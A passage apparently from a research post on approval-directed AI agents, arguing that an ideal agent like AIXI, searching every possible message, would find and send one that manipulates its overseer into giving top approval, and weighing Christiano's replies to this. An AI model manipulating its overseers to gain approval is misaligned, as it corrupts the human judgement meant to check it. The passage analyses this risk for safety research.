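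An ideal agent also searches much more thoroughly than a trained one. Suppose one of a million possible messages would manipulate the overseer into giving the highest possible approval. A training run that tries 1,000 different messages has about a 0.1% chance of including that one. AIXI compares all million, so it will send the manipulative message if it predicts the overseer's reaction correctly.

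One commenter raised this problem for Christiano's original proposal. If a program could simulate Hugh's response to every possible course of action, it would choose whichever description was best at brainwashing him. Christiano answered that Hugh should be smarter than whatever proposes the options, and that a search over single actions wouldn't find a manipulation that requires several. No person is smarter than AIXI, so only the second answer helps with an ideal agent, and only if no single action is enough to manipulate someone.

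The experiments also do not test what an ideal agent would believe about its approval. The theorem's diagram assumes that nothing can change a rating after the overseer gives it, so an AIXI with a one-step horizon could still face BoMAI's memory-cell problem, even if the overseer judged its action wisely.
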